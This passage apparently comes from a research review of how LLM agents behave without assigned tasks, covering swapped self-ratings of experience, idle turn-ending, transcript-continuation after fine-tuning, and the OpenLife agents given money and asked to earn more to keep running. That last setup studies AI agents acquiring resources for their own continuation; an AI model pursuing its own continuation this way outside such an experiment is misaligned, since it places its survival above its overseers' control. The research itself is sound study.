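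Szeider's study offers more direct evidence that a model continues the character in its transcript. After the ten cycles, he had each model take over the others' histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 rated itself 7.3 with GPT-5's histories, although GPT-5 had given itself 1.0 with the same text. These ratings show that both the transcript and the model affect how an agent describes itself, but they aren't evidence of experience.

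Another explanation is that an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer a request and then end its turn, and its reward training has probably seldom scored what it does when it has no task left. The island agents often ended their turns as if a person would write next, and sometimes they answered the harness's messages with only a full stop. In OpenLife, one agent's harness woke it every five minutes at night, and the agent used most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

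Kozachek and Srivastava's results fit this explanation less well, because an agent waiting for a request could have called "finish", and most didn't. But the harness required an action at every turn, so reading a file may have been the closest an agent could get to waiting. Researchers could test the role of training by comparing versions of one model from before and after each training stage, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, but none of these studies made that comparison.

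Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recordings of successful agent runs. During training, they tested the models by giving them a new task that the recorded next action no longer suited. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone in a drawer. Training on successful runs can strengthen the tendency to continue the transcript, so finding this tendency in a model doesn't rule out training as its cause.

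The last possibility is that the models can't do better. They could write files, since 86.0% of runs produced something when the prompt asked for a summary. Most could also find work that needed doing. For example, GLM-4.5-Air named an open issue in every directed run but worked on none of them. A model may still be unable to choose between issues or plan the work, and the summary task doesn't test either skill.

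Stronger models seem to be more active. An automated judge rated how playful each of the island agents' episodes was, and Opus 4.7's total score per run was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. But the total rises with the number of episodes, so it measures how much an agent does as well as how playful it is. The two models also had different training, which complicates this and every other comparison between models here. Apertus, with eight billion weights, produced something more often than any other model in the public-service study, so small size alone doesn't make an agent idle.

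Masumori and colleagues found that even the newer models were much better at solving problems someone assigned them than at finding the problems that would keep them running. OpenLife's agents started with $600 each and had to earn more to keep running. None earned enough, and the researchers began paying them $15 a day. The first money an agent earned on its own was $5, for a collection of its essays. The researchers blame the low earnings partly on an internet built for people, where an agent can't easily open an account.
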